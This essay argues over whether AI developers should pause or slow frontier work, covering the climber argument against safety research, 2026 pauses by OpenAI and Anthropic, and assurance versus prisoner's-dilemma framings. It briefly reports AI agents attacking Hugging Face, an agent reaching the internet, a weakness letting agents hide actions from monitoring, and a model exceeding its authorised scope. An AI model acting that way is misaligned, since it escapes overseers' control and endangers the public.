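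The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would place the burden of proof on those who want to build. OpenAI's proposed limits would also place it there, but developers would have to show only that their safeguards were adequate for the next level of capability. Altman adds that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The signatories want society to decide this before anyone builds a superintelligence. However, they are asking for a general ban, which leaves open what one company should do without one.

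### Can safety work make the eventual harm worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, question the assumption, shared by most defenders of staying at the frontier, that safety work at least does no harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks a bystander for chalk. He should refuse, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will help her climb to a height where falling would break her neck rather than an ankle.

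Cappelen and colleagues offer, as a puzzle, an argument that nobody should do AI safety work. It has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. The third is that safety work makes AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

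The natural reply is that safety work might prevent the failure altogether, but it would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that without it an early failure kills 10,000 people and ends the climb, and that with it any failure comes later and kills 10 million. The two courses have equal expected deaths when the chance of the later failure is

10,000 ÷ 10 million = 0.1 per cent.

Safety work would therefore have to succeed more than 999 times in 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it could, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires fine control that destruction does not. Even if AI improved safeguards as fast as it increased the danger, a short lapse would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse would cause a worse one.

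However, the calculation assumes that an early disaster would end the climb. If developers would carry on after 10,000 deaths, the larger disaster would still follow, and the safety work would at least have saved the first victims. Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning in their own example, in which someone can save a village even though a terrorist will destroy a town and a city regardless. But they reply that we cannot be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, led to pauses of a few weeks but did not end the climb.

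In any case, a developer could not act on the argument by neglecting its safeguards. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, consider a related proposal to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for an uncertain future benefit, and point out that someone who did nothing to prevent an accident will be unconvincing when campaigning about it. These objections are even stronger against a company whose own model would cause the accident.

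A commenter on LessWrong noticed that the climber story does not fit halting, the safety measure many people want most, because halting brings the climber down. The argument therefore counts only against safety work that helps a company build something stronger. One example is training models on human feedback, an alignment technique that Sterri and Skjelbred note was arguably crucial to the models' commercial success. A developer that stays at the frontier for the sake of safety has to keep its safety work from helping it build stronger systems, which it can do only by holding capabilities back while the safeguards improve.

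### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 July, employees of frontier developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan reported the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter did not commit anyone to using those tools. Amodei signed it. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, referred to a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

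Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Review after security incidents |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached the internet |
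| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

The summer figures come from *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, which Axios published in August, and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

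OpenAI's pauses came after failures, so they are better evidence that the company accepts a duty to contain its systems than that it accepts a duty to slow down. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

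Anthropic's delay in November is more significant because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on stronger successors. Smaller experiments continue, but the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving over 100 more employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

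OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced his delay, though a broker also recommended them that day. UA.News' Chinese edition quotes a Semafor editor, Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the developers because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, the delay was less of a sacrifice than it looked, and the claim that a company cannot afford to delay is harder to believe.

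OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This protected the public from misuse of the model, but it did not remove the danger of running such a model inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face had run.

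Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each company can meet its duties by holding back its own unsafe products. That is not enough, because the danger can begin before release and competition can tempt a company to hurry its tests. Some Meta employees had also signed the July letter.

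### Alone or together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to two prisoners who would both do better by cooperating, but who each gain by betraying the other. The comparison may be too generous to a company that says it fears extinction. Such a company's preferences may better fit an *assurance game*, in which each side wants to cooperate provided the other does.

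| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies stop | Second best | Best |
| It builds and its rival stops | Best | Second best |
| Both build | Third | Third |
| It stops and its rival builds | Worst | Worst |

Stopping alone is the worst outcome for a company in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. But in an assurance game, a company will stop once it can verify that its rival has stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep building unless it were punished for doing so. A company that thinks further building might kill everyone, including its own staff, should want all the builders to stop, unless it thinks the benefits are worth the risk.

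Mowshowitz, taking up a request by the blogger Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei has said only that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition can make a stop infeasible, and also undesirable if authoritarian states carry on. But if he would reject even a stop that bound those states too, his case for building would rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, rather than on competition. He defends that belief less than his other premises.

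Some philosophers think a person can have a duty to seek a joint solution without having a duty to act alone. In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that nobody is obliged to give up a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car for the sake of the climate, because one drive makes no difference, but that people should press their governments to act. A frontier developer can't excuse itself from acting alone on the same grounds, because it is one of a handful of companies and its stopping would make a difference, for better or worse.

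Whether a developer must stop on its own depends on whether its presence adds to the total danger or reduces it. If its work adds to the danger, it should stop whatever its rivals do, as a butcher may not sell tainted meat just because the shop next door does. If its presence makes everyone safer, stopping alone would harm the people the duty protects. It then has a duty to seek a joint stop, or at least a joint slowdown, and meanwhile to hold back as far as its lead over rivals allows. A developer that claims to be in this position should have to show its evidence to an outside party.

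It is fairly easy to check whether a company is sincere on this point. A sincere company would back common rules and outside checks, and would say in advance which limits it would accept if others did. It would also ask for the legal power to cooperate, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wants Congress to let regulators block models that are too dangerous and to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. He would keep existing liability and let states go further in most areas. His company, Anthropic, has a more mixed record. Critics attacked a draft bill it had promoted in Congress, and in October one of its lobbyists promised to revise how the bill treated state laws.

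OpenAI has been vaguer. Altman and Brockman do not say what role governments should have or what should happen to a company that breaks the common standards. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate it differently, which would make a shared limit hard to enforce.

Others can defeat a developer's sincere effort to slow AI development. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also disagrees that the industry should slow down. The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

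A company that has tried and failed to get an agreement has met its duty to try, but this does not give it permission to build whatever comes next. It must justify the added danger of each stronger model. Anthropic expects to decide in January whether to go ahead, and Amodei has said it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by then.
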